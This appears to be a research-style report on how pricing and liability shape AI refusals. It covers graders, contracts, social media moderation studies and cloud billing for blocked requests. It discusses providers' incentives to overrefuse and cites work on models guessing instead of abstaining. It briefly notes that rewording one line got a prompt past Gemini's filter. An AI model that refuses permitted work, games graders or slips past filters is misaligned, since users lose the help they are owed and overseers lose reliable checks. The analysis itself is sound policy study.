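Neither of these pay-for-quality models has a category for refusals. They treat a refusal like any other text, so its effect on the provider's income depends on how the grader scores it. Suppose a customer pays ten cents for a pass and nothing for a fail. An answer costs one cent to compute and a refusal costs a tenth of a cent. Of 1,000 requests, 50 are harmful. The grader scores replies only on how fully they do what the user asked. It passes 80% of answers, including answers to harmful requests, and fails every refusal.

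Two other graders are possible. The second fails answers to harmful requests and passes refusals of them, which are justified refusals. The third does the same and also passes unjustified refusals. The table shows the provider's profit, excluding liability and goodwill.

| Provider's policy | Fails every refusal | Passes justified refusals | Passes every refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | $70.00 | $66.00 | $66.00 |
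| Refuse the 50 harmful requests | $66.45 | $71.45 | $71.45 |
| Refuse those and 50 harmless ones | $62.90 | $67.90 | $72.90 |
| Refuse everything | −$1.00 | $4.00 | $99.00 |

Under the first grader, a provider paid for performance earns most by answering everything, including requests it should refuse. Under the second, it earns most by refusing all harmful requests and no others. Under the third, refusing everything is most profitable because each refusal earns full pay and takes almost no computing.

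The second grader solves the problem only when the provider knows which requests are harmful. If the provider has to guess, and bears none of the harm itself, it does best financially to refuse only when the chance of harm is above 39%, which is far too high a threshold for a question about weapons. The customer can't fix this with a fine, because contracts of this kind usually rule out negative payments, but it could offer a larger reward for justified refusals. The reward would have to be about $7 to lower the threshold to 1%. At that reward, if the grader misclassified just over 1% of unjustified refusals as justified, the provider would earn more by refusing a harmless request than by answering it, and would overblock.

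The choice of grader matters less when the provider is liable for the harm it causes. If the provider loses $10 each time it answers a harmful request, its threshold is 0.71% under the first grader and 0.70% under the second.

Many real graders resemble the first one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) studies tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of a four-choice exam, in which a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average and declining earns nothing. The scoring works the same way for safety refusals, although these usually involve questions the model could answer, while the papers concern questions it can't.

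Paying providers according to user ratings would not help, because it would reward making up an answer over declining to give one. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinations, which are false answers that a model presents as fact. When refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised their average rating from 1.23 to 1.91, but they were still rated lowest.

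*UtilityBench* (2026) scores models by awarding a point for a correct answer or for refusing an unanswerable question, and subtracting points for a wrong answer. It also penalizes refusing an answerable question, because the user must then get help elsewhere. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) puts such a penalty in dollars as a "price of abstention", the amount a user would pay to avoid getting no answer. Both papers measure the user's loss from abstention, but neither models how a provider responds to being paid.

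Converting a model's score into a payment can let a provider earn money without running the model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) includes a setting that gives 0.15 points for a correct answer, minus 0.85 for a wrong one and zero for abstaining. A model that maximises its score answers only when it is more than 85% sure. If payments can't be negative, a customer could add 0.85 to each score and pay $1 for a correct answer, nothing for a wrong one and $0.85 for abstaining. The model's best decisions would stay the same, but a provider could collect $0.85 per question by abstaining every time.

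### Checking selected replies

A grader that recognises justified refusals may need human reviewers, who cost money. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies customers who run a cheap check first and pay for a better one only when the first result warrants it. Finding the best contract is hard in general, and so is getting within any fixed factor of the customer's best result. Finding the best contract becomes manageable when the provider has only a few models to choose from, or when the two checks are independent for any given model. If the checks are independent and the customer wants the most expensive model, one of the best contracts pays the provider only when the checks return one particular combination of results.

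The first test of selective checks used 805 general prompts and three older OpenAI models. The cheap check was whether a reply exceeded 250 characters, and the expensive one was a human comparison with a reply from GPT-4 Turbo. Under the best contract, the customer orders the human comparison only for short replies. The customer pays 47 cents for each short reply the reviewer prefers, nothing for other short replies, and three cents for any long reply. Assuming a better answer is worth $2, the customer's net benefit was $1.00, 14% more than under the best contract without selective checks. In a second test, on software repairs, the customer did best by running the extra checks on code that had passed every initial test when the checks were cheap, on code that had failed every initial test when they cost more, and on no code when they cost more still.

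The contract for general prompts would penalize short refusals. A one-sentence refusal is under 250 characters, so a reviewer would compare it with a full answer and probably reject it, and the provider would earn nothing. If the provider padded the refusal to 300 characters, it would earn three cents.

A contract that covers refusals could use the same method. Software can recognise most refusals easily, so the customer in the grader example could send the 50 or 100 refused requests to a reviewer instead of all 1,000. The review would catch unjustified refusals but miss every harmful request that the provider answered, so a provider that answered everything would never face a review. To detect under-refusal, the customer would also have to check some of the answers.

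### Customers who can leave

Most customers can cancel an AI service at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this can make simple forms of payment for quality fail. Suppose the customer pays for each success and leaves after the first. The provider collects one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model that reaches a success at the lowest cost. In the paper's data, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 1.22 times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but cost 3.36 times as much to run. A first success with Opus therefore cost about 2.75 times as much, so the provider would use Sonnet.

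Another simple contract pays a large sum only if every task succeeds. If the customer leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid, and it again has no reason to use the better model. By inference, this contract penalizes refusals especially heavily, because a single justified refusal cancels the payment for all the work before it if the grader counts it as a failure.

The main theorem gives a contract that works no matter when the customer leaves. On leaving, the customer checks whether the record of successes and failures is at least as likely under the better model as under the cheaper one. If so, the customer pays the provider the full sum, and otherwise nothing. The sum must be larger when the better model costs more to run or is harder to distinguish from the cheaper one. Velasevic and colleagues used published results on 50 software tasks to calculate a contract that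 would make a provider prefer Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 3.7. The same contract would make the provider prefer Sonnet 4.5 to every other Claude model on the leaderboard.

This contract tolerates some failures, but it has no separate category for refusals either. If the success rates are 61% for Opus and 50% for the older Sonnet, a record of six successes and four failures is more likely under Opus, so the provider receives the full sum. One of those successes, however, might be a fluent answer to a harmful request. If the provider had refused that request and the grader had counted the refusal as a failure, the record would be five and five, which is more likely under Sonnet, and the provider would receive nothing. Leaving the refusal out would give five successes and four failures, which is only slightly more likely under Opus, so the provider would again receive the full sum. The customer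 could also relax the test so that an honest provider loses its payment less often, but the maximum payment would have to rise.

All these quality contracts assume the customer can set the terms. Velasevic and colleagues list bargaining power among their assumptions, and Artola Velasco and colleagues point out that in existing AI services the provider alone sets the pricing mechanism. A large hospital group might negotiate how a grader treats refusals, but a student with a homework app has to accept the provider's billing rule or go elsewhere.

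## What social media moderation and liability law show about overblocking

Models of AI pricing leave out the decision to block something for safety, but researchers have studied that decision for years on social media, where platforms choose which of their users' posts to remove. Platforms differ in how they earn money and in their legal liability for mistakes. The research on revenue is mostly theoretical, while the research on legal risk also includes experiments and counts of real removals.

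### Advertising and subscription platforms

*Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) models a single platform that decides how much content to remove. Users are spread evenly along a scale from 0 (those who post the mildest content) to 1 (those who post the most extreme). The scale is meant for material such as threats and graphic violence, which nearly everyone dislikes to some degree, and not for partisan arguments.

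The platform picks a cutoff, y, and removes every post above it. Users whose posts it would remove stay away. If everyone between x and y has joined, a user at x gets this much from the platform:

U(x) = αx + v − (y² − x²)/2

Here αx is the pleasure of posting, which is greater for extreme users, and v is the pleasure of reading when nothing offends. The last term is the displeasure of reading posts more extreme than one's own, and milder posts cause none. A user joins if U(x) is at least zero or, on a subscription platform, at least the fee.

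Suppose v is 0.245 and α is 0.1. An advertising platform earns the same amount from each user, so it wants as many users as possible. If it removes nothing, mild users find the site too unpleasant, and only the most extreme 38% join. Lowering the cutoff drives away some extreme users but attracts a larger number of mild ones. The platform keeps gaining users until the cutoff reaches √(2v), or 0.70, where even the mildest user joins. Lowering it further can only drive users away.

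A subscription platform's revenue is its fee multiplied by its number of users. To keep the mildest user, it can charge at most v − y²/2, so a stricter cutoff allows a higher fee but leaves fewer users. Revenue is highest at a cutoff of √(2v/3), or 0.40, with a fee of 0.163. At the advertising platform's cutoff of 0.70, the mildest user would not be willing to pay any fee.

Liu and colleagues compare both platforms with a social planner who maximises the total benefit to users. With these numbers, the planner's cutoff is 0.55. If the cutoff were 0.6, a user at that cutoff would gain 0.305 from posting and reading but reduce milder users' benefit by 0.36 in total, so the planner would remove that user's posts. The advertising platform keeps them because that user also sees ads. If the cutoff were 0.5, a user at that cutoff would gain 0.295 and reduce others' benefit by 0.25, so the planner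 would keep that user's posts. The subscription platform removes them so that it can charge everyone else more.

The ranking changes if users care more about posting. The table shows the cutoffs when α rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

| Who decides | Cutoff if α = 0.1 | Cutoff if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising platform | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Social planner | 0.55 | Removes nothing |
| Subscription platform | 0.40 | Removes nothing |

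When α is 0.5, the subscription platform does best if it removes nothing and charges a fee of 0.35, which only the most extreme 29% of users will pay. The planner also removes nothing, because extreme users now gain so much from posting. The advertising platform still removes posts, so it is too strict. The paper's best-known result, that subscription platforms are too strict and advertising platforms too lax, holds only when the planner and both platforms would all remove some posts. Liu and colleagues therefore expect subscription platforms to have either the most extreme content or the least.

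They checked these predictions against 103 real platforms, paying online workers to grade the written moderation policies. Only two platforms did no moderation, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Platforms funded by advertising tended to have less restrictive policies than those funded by subscriptions. Both findings fit the model, but the first is based on only two platforms, and a written policy may differ from what a company removes in practice.

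Liu and colleagues also consider filters that make mistakes. The filter removes posts above the cutoff with probability ½ + k and posts below it with probability ½ − k. It is perfect when k is ½ and no better than a coin toss when k is zero. A subscription platform always gains from a more accurate filter because it can raise both its fee and its number of users. An advertising platform may prefer a less accurate one even if accuracy is free. If users don't much mind having their posts deleted, the extreme users kept by a slightly worse filter outnumber the mild users lost. If they mind a lot, the advertising platform also prefers a perfect filter. These results rest partly on numerical searches instead of full proofs.

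### When advertisers object

In the main version of that model, advertisers pay the same for each user whatever appears next to their ads, but real advertisers are more selective. After Elon Musk took over Twitter in 2022, GroupM, the world's biggest buyer of advertising space, classed the site as high-risk, and several luxury brands paused their ads or left.

Madio and Quinn (2025), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, build this concern into a model of a platform that earns all its revenue from advertisers. The platform hosts some content that is lawful but "unsafe" for brands. Removing it protects advertisers' reputations, but it also changes the size of the audience, which shrinks if users enjoy unsafe content and grows if they dislike it. In the simplest version, the platform removes nothing when

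λ < rϕ

where λ is an advertiser's loss from unsafe content, r is its revenue per viewer and ϕ is how much users enjoy that content. In other words, the platform leaves everything up when the extra viewers are worth more to advertisers than the damage to their brands.

Madio and Quinn find that an advertising platform removes too much when users hardly care about unsafe content but advertisers would lose a lot from it. It tends to remove too little when users strongly dislike such content, because more removals would attract more advertisers and the extra ads would annoy users. Stronger competition for users also tends to make platforms more lenient.

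YouTube's history suggests that advertiser pressure changes what platforms allow. Advertisers left the site in an episode known as the "Adpocalypse", and YouTube responded with a stricter policy. According to a 2023 study by Andres and colleagues, cited by Madio and Quinn, video makers then shifted their efforts towards Patreon, where they earn money from subscriptions instead of ads.

### Legal risk and wrongful removals

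Legal risk gives platforms another reason to remove posts. Under a system called notice and takedown, anyone can notify a host that a user's post breaks the law. The host can face damages or fines for leaving an illegal post up, but it usually pays nothing for removing a lawful one. According to a list of studies from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021), a company with a rule of "if in doubt, take it down" may be acting rationally. In the refusal threshold, the host's L (its loss from wrongly allowing something) is large, and its G (the goodwill it loses by wrongly blocking something) is small.

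Researchers have tested hosts by sending them false complaints. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom opened accounts with ten internet providers and posted an 1871 text by the famous Dutch author Multatuli, with a notice that it was out of copyright. The group then complained in the name of an invented rights holder, and seven of the ten providers removed or blocked the text. In a smaller test, Oxford researchers posted a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A British provider removed it without question, while an American one first demanded a formal statement under penalty of perjury. Both samples are tiny, but the texts were clearly legal.

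Evidence from real complaints covers far more cases but is harder to interpret. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2017) examined copyright notices sent to Google. The study reviewed more than 108 million requests, according to Search Engine Land's *Columbia University researchers claim 28% of Google’s URL takedown requests are invalid*. It found that 28.4% raised clear questions about their validity and 4.2% targeted sites that did not contain the work in question. A flawed notice can still identify a real violation, so these figures measure the quality of the complaints, not the number of wrongful removals.

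Parody removals are a closer measure of overblocking, because copyright law often protects parodies. Erickson and Kretschmer followed 1,839 music video parodies that users uploaded in 2012. After four years, 40.8% were gone, and copyright notices accounted for 32.9% of the removals. Changes in parody law did not affect how often the videos were removed.

The clearest evidence on incentives comes from a laboratory experiment. Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, had 148 students play a game that copied the incentives of notice and takedown without mentioning the internet. One player, the "provider", had 15 seconds to judge whether a maze had a solution, as half of them did. Answering yes removed the other player's content. Each wrong decision to keep content added ten percentage points to the provider's risk of losing all its earnings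 from a set of five rounds. A wrongful removal cost the other player four tokens and the provider almost nothing.

A provider received ten tokens a round, so wrongly keeping content cost it about five tokens on average. Wrongly removing content cost it at most a quarter of a token on average, because a protest cost the provider one token and took effect a quarter of the time. The formula for the refusal threshold implies that a provider should have removed any content with more than about a 5% chance of deserving removal.

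The players acting as providers learned to remove content when in doubt. They got 28% of their decisions wrong in the first 15 rounds and 42% in the last 15, and the share of mistakes that were wrongful removals rose from 59% to 72%. In the last 15 rounds, they removed 65% of the content, although only half deserved removal.

Fiala and Husovec then let half the groups use an appeals body. A player whose content the provider had removed could pay five tokens to appeal, and the provider had to cover the cost if the appeal succeeded. Wrongful removals fell from 30% to 19% of decisions, but wrong decisions to keep content rose from 12% to 18%. The total error rate in providers' first decisions fell only from 42% to 37%, a difference that could be due to chance. Making wrongful removals costly mainly changed which mistakes providers made, as the threshold formula predicts when G rises and the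 provider's judgement stays the same. However, providers' accuracy on the easy mazes did improve, from 61% to 74%.

In the experiment, 75% of cases ended correctly after appeals, compared with 58% without an appeals body. Most of that gain came from the appeals body itself, which by design never made a mistake. The players were also students solving mazes, not lawyers or moderators, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

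### Germany's fines and Europe's appeals

Germany set a stronger penalty in its 2017 Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million for systematically failing to remove illegal content. The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024) tracked 1,276,731 comments on 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden, of which 43,497 disappeared over two weeks in 2023. Legal experts judged that between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments they examined were lawful. The highest figure was for Facebook in Germany, and the think tank suggests the threat of fines could be the reason.

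That explanation is plausible, but the study cannot establish it. The researchers couldn't tell whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. Many of the lawful comments were spam or abuse, which platforms may ban under their own rules. Deletion rates also weren't consistently higher in Germany. On YouTube, 11.46% of comments disappeared in Germany and 7.23% in France, but on Facebook the rates were 0.58% in Germany and 1.19% in France.

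Another study of the same law, the Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG*, found that it had not pushed platforms into removing posts before reviewing them. Removal rates for posts that users reported ranged from 10.8% at Twitter to 21.2% at Facebook, even though platforms faced a potential fine of €50 million.

More recent European figures show many mistakes but leave their cause uncertain. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge moderation decisions. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. Users choose which decisions to contest, so the error rate across all decisions is probably lower. According to European Commission figures reported by Agence Europe, 99% of moderation decisions in the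 first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms rather than removing content reported as illegal. Fear of liability therefore cannot directly explain most removals, although a company may write broad terms partly to avoid legal trouble.

Platforms also err by leaving things up. Appeals Centre Europe, a body that settles disputes outside the courts, overturned 52% of the removals it was able to review and 63% of the decisions to leave up content that a user had reported as harmful. These disputed cases are not a random sample, but they show that legal pressure has not eliminated under-removal.

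### How far the analogy holds for AI

The ranking of advertising and subscription platforms depends on users reading each other's posts, so it does not apply to private AI services. If a student asks a chatbot about chlorine gas, no other user sees the reply. Without the displeasure of reading extreme posts, the formula for a user's benefit becomes αx + v, which is positive for everyone. An advertising platform would then lose users by removing anything, and a subscription platform would lose the customers willing to pay most, so neither would remove anything to please its other users.

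The finding that subscription platforms are too strict is therefore not evidence about whether AI subscriptions cause overblocking. AI subscriptions may cause it for a different reason, because each answer costs money to compute. The model also has no equivalent of per-token pricing, since an advertising platform earns money from each user and a seller of tokens earns money from each answer.

Madio and Quinn's result about advertisers applies better to AI, because it needs only a paying business that worries about its reputation. A bank that puts an AI model in its customer app resembles an advertiser, since an offensive reply could embarrass it. A developer that earns most of its revenue from such businesses may refuse requests that the apps' users would want answered. But in Madio and Quinn's model, a social media platform sets one policy for everybody, while an AI provider can let each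 business choose its own filter, as AWS does. A bank can then choose a strict filter without making the service stricter for a novelist.

Computing costs also change the incentives. Keeping one more post online costs a platform very little, and in Madio and Quinn's model a stricter policy costs more to enforce, but an AI provider can save on computing by refusing more requests. This could reverse Liu and colleagues' result about better filters. A more accurate filter might let an AI company charge more for a subscription, as in their model, but each harmless request it stops refusing adds to the computing bill. For a subscription service, correcting false positives is profitable only if higher fees or better customer retention cover that cost. A provider paid by the token earns a margin on each extra answer immediately, so it may have more reason than a subscription service to reduce false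 positives.

A token seller that bore none of the harm would also profit from harmful requests its filter missed, much as the advertising platform can profit when its filter misses extreme users.

Of the findings about social media, the effect of liability applies best to AI, because it doesn't depend on an audience or a particular revenue model. An AI provider could have an even stronger incentive than a host to refuse when in doubt. Notice-and-takedown rules protect a host until someone complains about a user's post, whereas an AI provider writes the reply itself and has to decide before anyone can complain. But a model can leave out a dangerous step and answer the rest of the question, while a host mostly has to choose between keeping a post and removing it.

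Wrongful refusals probably also hurt AI providers more than wrongful takedowns hurt hosts. The victim of a wrongful takedown often pays the host nothing and rarely objects. Fiala and Husovec report that, in many of the available figures, users formally contest less than 1% of removals. In Jon Penney's 2019 survey of 1,296 people, only 34% said they would challenge a takedown they believed was mistaken. An AI customer is often paying for the service and can take a refused question to a competitor.

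Fiala and Husovec note that Google acts on many doubtful copyright notices but disputes many requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to drop results about them. They suggest that Google resists these requests because complete and accurate search results are central to its product. Answers are just as central to an AI service, so its provider has a commercial reason to avoid overblocking that an ordinary web host lacks.

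## What cloud providers charge when text is blocked

When a filter blocks a harmless request, the customer gets no answer and may still be charged. The cloud providers Microsoft, Amazon and Google have published rules that help determine whether the customer pays. Some of these rules depend on HTTP status codes, the three-digit numbers that web services attach to their responses. A 200 means success, a code in the 400s usually means a problem with the request, and a code in the 500s means the service failed.

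### Microsoft: paying for processing

Microsoft sells AI models on its Azure cloud through a platform now called Foundry. As of July 2025, Microsoft's *Plan to manage costs for Azure AI Foundry Models* said customers would pay for any request the service processed, even if it ended in an error, such as a 400 error from a content filter or a 408 error from a timeout. Customers did not pay for requests the service rejected without processing, such as those that failed a login check (401) or exceeded a rate limit (429). Microsoft's page for OpenAI's models had the same rule in December 2025.

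The rule was still in place on 17 April 2026, when Microsoft again listed the content filter among the errors that customers pay for. By 25 May, Microsoft had replaced it with a vaguer one. Charges now depend on "whether billable processing occurred" and on how the particular meter works, not on status codes alone. Microsoft advises customers to treat their invoices and meter records as authoritative. The new text doesn't mention content filters, so customers can find out whether Microsoft still charges for blocked prompts only by sending some requests and checking the bill.

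In April 2026, Microsoft's *Content streaming* gave more detail on charges for streamed replies. If the filter blocks the prompt, the customer pays for "prompt evaluation". If the filter stops the reply, the customer pays for the prompt and for every token the model generated before the block. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter stops the reply because the model is reproducing protected text.

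Customers can also run the filter alongside the stream instead of ahead of it. Text then arrives faster, but the filter may not flag a violation until about 1,000 characters later. The customer pays for those characters, roughly 250 tokens, and then has to delete them from the user's screen.

### Amazon: paying for each step

Amazon's AWS charges separately for the model and for Guardrails, the filter it sells on its Bedrock service. As of September 2026, if Guardrails blocks a prompt, AWS charges only for checking it. If Guardrails blocks a reply, AWS charges for processing the prompt, generating the reply, and checking both. A blocked reply therefore costs as much as a delivered one of the same length.

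### Google: paying for successful requests

Google sells its Gemini models to developers directly and through Google Cloud. For direct customers, Google's *Billing* stated in October 2026 that requests that fail with a 400 or 500 error are free but still count against the customer's quota. A developer close to the limit could therefore be unable to make a later request because an earlier one was wrongly blocked.

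Google Cloud has a similar rule. According to its *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, as of late November 2026, customers pay only for requests that return a 200 status code. On 13 November, Google Cloud added an exception for Gemini 4, which can write up to a million tokens in one reply. Once a reply passes 32,000 tokens, the customer pays for the tokens that can be retrieved, even if the request times out. At the price of Gemini 4 Neon, 32,000 output tokens cost 48 cents, so without the exception Google Cloud would forgo at least that much each time such a long reply failed.

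Neither rule mentions safety filters, so the charge for a block depends on how Google reports it. A block reported as a 400 error would be free. But the samples in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* look like ordinary responses, with fields for the reason and the number of tokens, and they don't show a status code. If Google sends them with a 200, the customer pays something.

The sample of a blocked reply shows 38 tokens for the prompt and none for the output, which would fit a charge for the prompt alone. In 2024, when a filter blocked a response from PaLM, an older family of models, Google Cloud charged for the input but not the output.

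Some customers believe they pay more than this. In a 2026 forum thread, *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, one complains of paying for replies that the filter then deletes. In an earlier thread about lost connections, *Do I get charged for generated tokens if client disconnects*, someone replied that customers pay for every token the model has generated, even if it never reaches them. That answer wasn't about safety blocks, and neither thread includes an invoice.

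### OpenAI: no specific rule

OpenAI appears to have no published rule on what customers pay for refused text. According to an unofficial answer in *Content filtered and charging*, on its customer forum, a model-written refusal costs the same per token as any other reply. This follows from ordinary per-token pricing and should hold at the other companies too.

A short refusal can still be expensive if the model reasons first. In *Why do models block normal requests as out-of-policy content?*, a customer reports paying for a one-sentence refusal from o1, a model that writes hidden reasoning before it replies. The customer had asked for help with an article that mentioned VPNs. Another user attributed the charge to reasoning about whether the request broke OpenAI's policies.

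Developers can avoid some of these charges by running OpenAI's free moderation check first and dropping flagged prompts before sending them to the model. As of November 2026, OpenAI also lets developers request moderation scores along with the answer, but the model "still generates normally", so the developer presumably pays for the reply even if the app withholds it because of the scores.

### One prompt under each rule

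Google Cloud charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Gemini 4 Neon. At those prices, a 2,000-token prompt costs 0.6 cents. A 60-token refusal adds 0.09 cents, and 800 tokens of an answer add 1.2 cents.

The first table shows what the customer pays under Azure's April 2026 rule, excluding any filter fee. It is based on the assumption that Azure charges the normal input rate for "prompt evaluation".

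| Billing rule | Filter blocks the prompt | Model writes a refusal | Filter blocks the reply after 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | $0.0060 | $0.0069 | $0.0180 |
| Bedrock | $0 | $0.0069 | $0.0180 |
| Google, if a block is an error | $0 | $0.0069 | $0 |
| Google, if it charges for the prompt only | $0.0060 | $0.0069 | $0.0060 |

Blocking the prompt never costs the customer more than stopping at any other stage. Under either of Google's two possible rules, a late block costs the same as a block on the prompt. On Azure and Bedrock, a late block costs far more than any other outcome that leaves the customer without an answer.

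The second table shows what the seller earns if, as in the earlier worked model, computing costs a third of the price and a filter that stops the prompt uses almost no computing.

| Billing rule | Filter blocks the prompt | Model writes a refusal | Filter blocks the reply after 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | $0.0060 | $0.0046 | $0.0120 |
| Bedrock | $0 | $0.0046 | $0.0120 |
| Google, if a block is an error | $0 | $0.0046 | −$0.0060 |
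| Google, if it charges for the prompt only | $0.0060 | $0.0046 | $0 |

Late blocks are the most profitable kind of refusal on Azure and Bedrock, but a block after 800 tokens earns the seller no more than delivering those tokens would. If the full answer would have run to 1,500 tokens, the seller would have earned 1.9 cents by letting the model finish. Sellers on these terms lose little by blocking late, and nothing if the answer was already complete.

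A charge for blocked prompts can make refusing more profitable than answering, because the seller collects the input price without running the model. In this example, refusing is more profitable when the answer would have been shorter than 200 tokens. A company that uses a model to label long emails as spam or not spam gets one-word answers, so the seller would earn 0.6 cents from blocking an email and 0.4 cents from labelling it.

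The billing rule affects the refusal threshold most once the model has finished an answer. Suppose again that answering a harmful request costs the seller $10 and refusing a harmless one costs five cents in goodwill. A seller that gets paid either way should block the finished answer if the chance of harm is above 0.50%, while one that gives up the whole 1.8 cents by blocking should do so only above 0.68%.

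### When the seller also charges for the filter

In December 2024, AWS cut the price of content filters by 80% and of denied topics by 85%, in both cases to $0.15 per 1,000 text units (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*, 2024). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* still listed the filters as a separate item in July 2026, at about €0.26 per 1,000 text units in its European cloud.

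If a text unit holds up to 1,000 characters, like the "text record" Microsoft uses to bill for Content Safety, the 2,000-token prompt has about eight units, and one kind of check on it costs 0.12 cents at the dollar price. Checking the 800-token reply costs another 0.06 cents, bringing the price of a late block on Bedrock to 1.98 cents. Before the price cut, a content filter would have cost 0.6 cents for the prompt alone, the same as the model's input charge for it.

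This fee gives AWS a reason to sell more checks but not to make them stricter, because AWS charges for checking text whether or not the text is blocked. AWS earns more when a prompt passes, because it can then also charge for the model's work and for checking the reply. Even when a customer uses Guardrails with a model hosted elsewhere, so that AWS earns nothing from the model, it collects 0.12 cents for a blocked prompt and 0.18 cents for an answered one.

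It may also lead some developers to filter too little. Screening 1,000 of these prompts costs $1.20. If the model would have declined the harmful ones anyway, each early block saves the customer 0.69 cents, so the filter would have to block 174 of the 1,000 to pay for itself. A developer who cares mainly about cost would leave the filter off and rely on the model to refuse.

Microsoft may charge for its filter too, but the answers on its support forum conflict. In *Are we charged of the customized or the defaultV2 content filter* (Singh, 2025), a volunteer moderator wrote that the default filter costs nothing extra. In *What is the architectural relationship between Azure AI Content Safety and Azure* (Jonathan, 2026), a moderator from Microsoft's external staff wrote that Microsoft bills the checks made by Foundry's guardrails as use of Content Safety. According to an AI-generated answer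 in the same thread, the documentation consulted for it did not settle the point. Both moderators could be right if Microsoft bills its default filter differently from filters that customers configure. If the second moderator is right, an Azure customer could pay twice for a blocked prompt, once for the check and once for prompt evaluation.

### The Gemini 3.1 Pro complaint

If Google charges nothing for blocks, it would earn more by letting the model write a refusal. In a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, *Issue: Gemini 3.1 Pro charges tokens for safety-rejected requests*, one customer accused the company of making that switch. According to the post, Gemini 3 Pro blocked unsafe prompts without using tokens, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google adds a hidden safety instruction to the prompt, and the model reasons about the request and writes a refusal. By this account, the customer pays for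 the prompt, the hidden instruction, the reasoning and the refusal.

Google Cloud charges $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a 2,000-token prompt and a 60-token refusal cost 0.47 cents. Reasoning tokens cost the same as other output tokens. If the model reasoned for 500 tokens before declining, the bill would rise to 1.07 cents, plus the cost of the hidden instruction. The post includes no token counts or invoice.

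Google had not replied in the thread by 30 April 2026, and it doesn't seem to have responded publicly since. The accusation therefore rests on one customer's account, part of which is doubtful. The customer says the old blocks carried the code SAFETY, but Google Cloud uses that code when a filter stops a reply the model has already begun generating. Agarwal's post in another thread, *Getting PROHIBITED_CONTENT error with Gemini 3 pro API*, shows a blocked request that reported 1,094 prompt tokens. Google may have counted those tokens without charging for them, so the old blocks could still have been free.

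Customers could test much of the complaint themselves. Google provides a free tool that counts the tokens in a prompt. If the prompt token count in Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses were regularly much higher than the tool's count, and only for unsafe requests, that would suggest a hidden instruction. The responses also list the number of reasoning tokens, and the invoice would show whether Google had charged for them.

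Even if the complaint is accurate, Google could have had a better reason than revenue. Agarwal found that rewording a single line sometimes got a blocked prompt through, and someone replying in that thread conceded that Google's filters are strict and "can over-trigger". A model that evaluates the whole request might refuse fewer harmless requests. The change could then make each refusal more expensive but refusals less common.

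The customer proposed that Google bring back free blocks for clearly unsafe prompts, keep the written refusals but label them and waive the charge, or at least show customers the hidden instruction so they can check their costs. Waiving the charge would keep any gain in accuracy and remove the financial motive, but Google would then have to pay for the reasoning.

### Who sets the filter

These billing rules determine who pays for a block, but they don't explain why the filter is so strict. Often the company that earns money from the block didn't choose the setting. On Bedrock, the customer configures Guardrails, but AWS keeps some control because it automatically updates the models behind the filter. AWS advises customers to keep testing their settings.

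Google also leaves much of the choice to customers. Its adjustable filters, which cover hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content, have been off by default since Gemini 2.5 Flash. Customers can't turn off the filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information. With the adjustable filters off, the model has to do more of the refusing, and customers pay for the refusals it writes. That arrangement would suit both a company looking for revenue and developers tired of false positives.

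Microsoft's change of wording in spring 2026 has a similar problem, because it might have followed a change in charges or only a decision to promise less in writing. To find out whether billing influenced the filter, a researcher would need to know when the charges themselves changed and what share of harmless prompts the filter blocked before and after.

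## Charging for refusals to deter misuse: Anthropic and xAI

Microsoft described its charge for blocked prompts as payment for processing. Anthropic and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, also charge for some requests that they block before the model replies. Anthropic, however, says it charges to disrupt misuse. xAI gives no reason in its price list, but calls the charge a "usage guideline violation fee", which suggests a penalty.

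### Anthropic's billed categories

Anthropic charges customers for some pre-output refusals and not others, depending on the policy-area label, if any, that it attaches to the refusal. The table shows the rules as of November 2026 and the model that takes over from a Fable model in the Claude apps.

| Label | What the request might do | Pre-output refusal billed | Fallback model |
|---|---|---|---|
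| bio | Enable biological harm | Yes | Opus 5 |
| frontier_llm | Help build competing AI models | Yes | Opus 5 |
| reasoning_extraction | Make the model reveal its internal reasoning | Yes | None |
| cyber | Enable cyber harm | No | Opus 4.8 |
| general_harms | Break another part of the usage policy | No | Not listed |
| No label | Not specified | No | Not listed |

In the billed categories, the customer pays the refusing model's normal rate for input only, because the model has written nothing. A refused 2,000-token question to Claude Fable 5.2 costs 1.6 cents. Anthropic applies these rules on every platform that sells Claude. All refusals, billed or not, also count against the customer's rate limit, which caps use over a given period.

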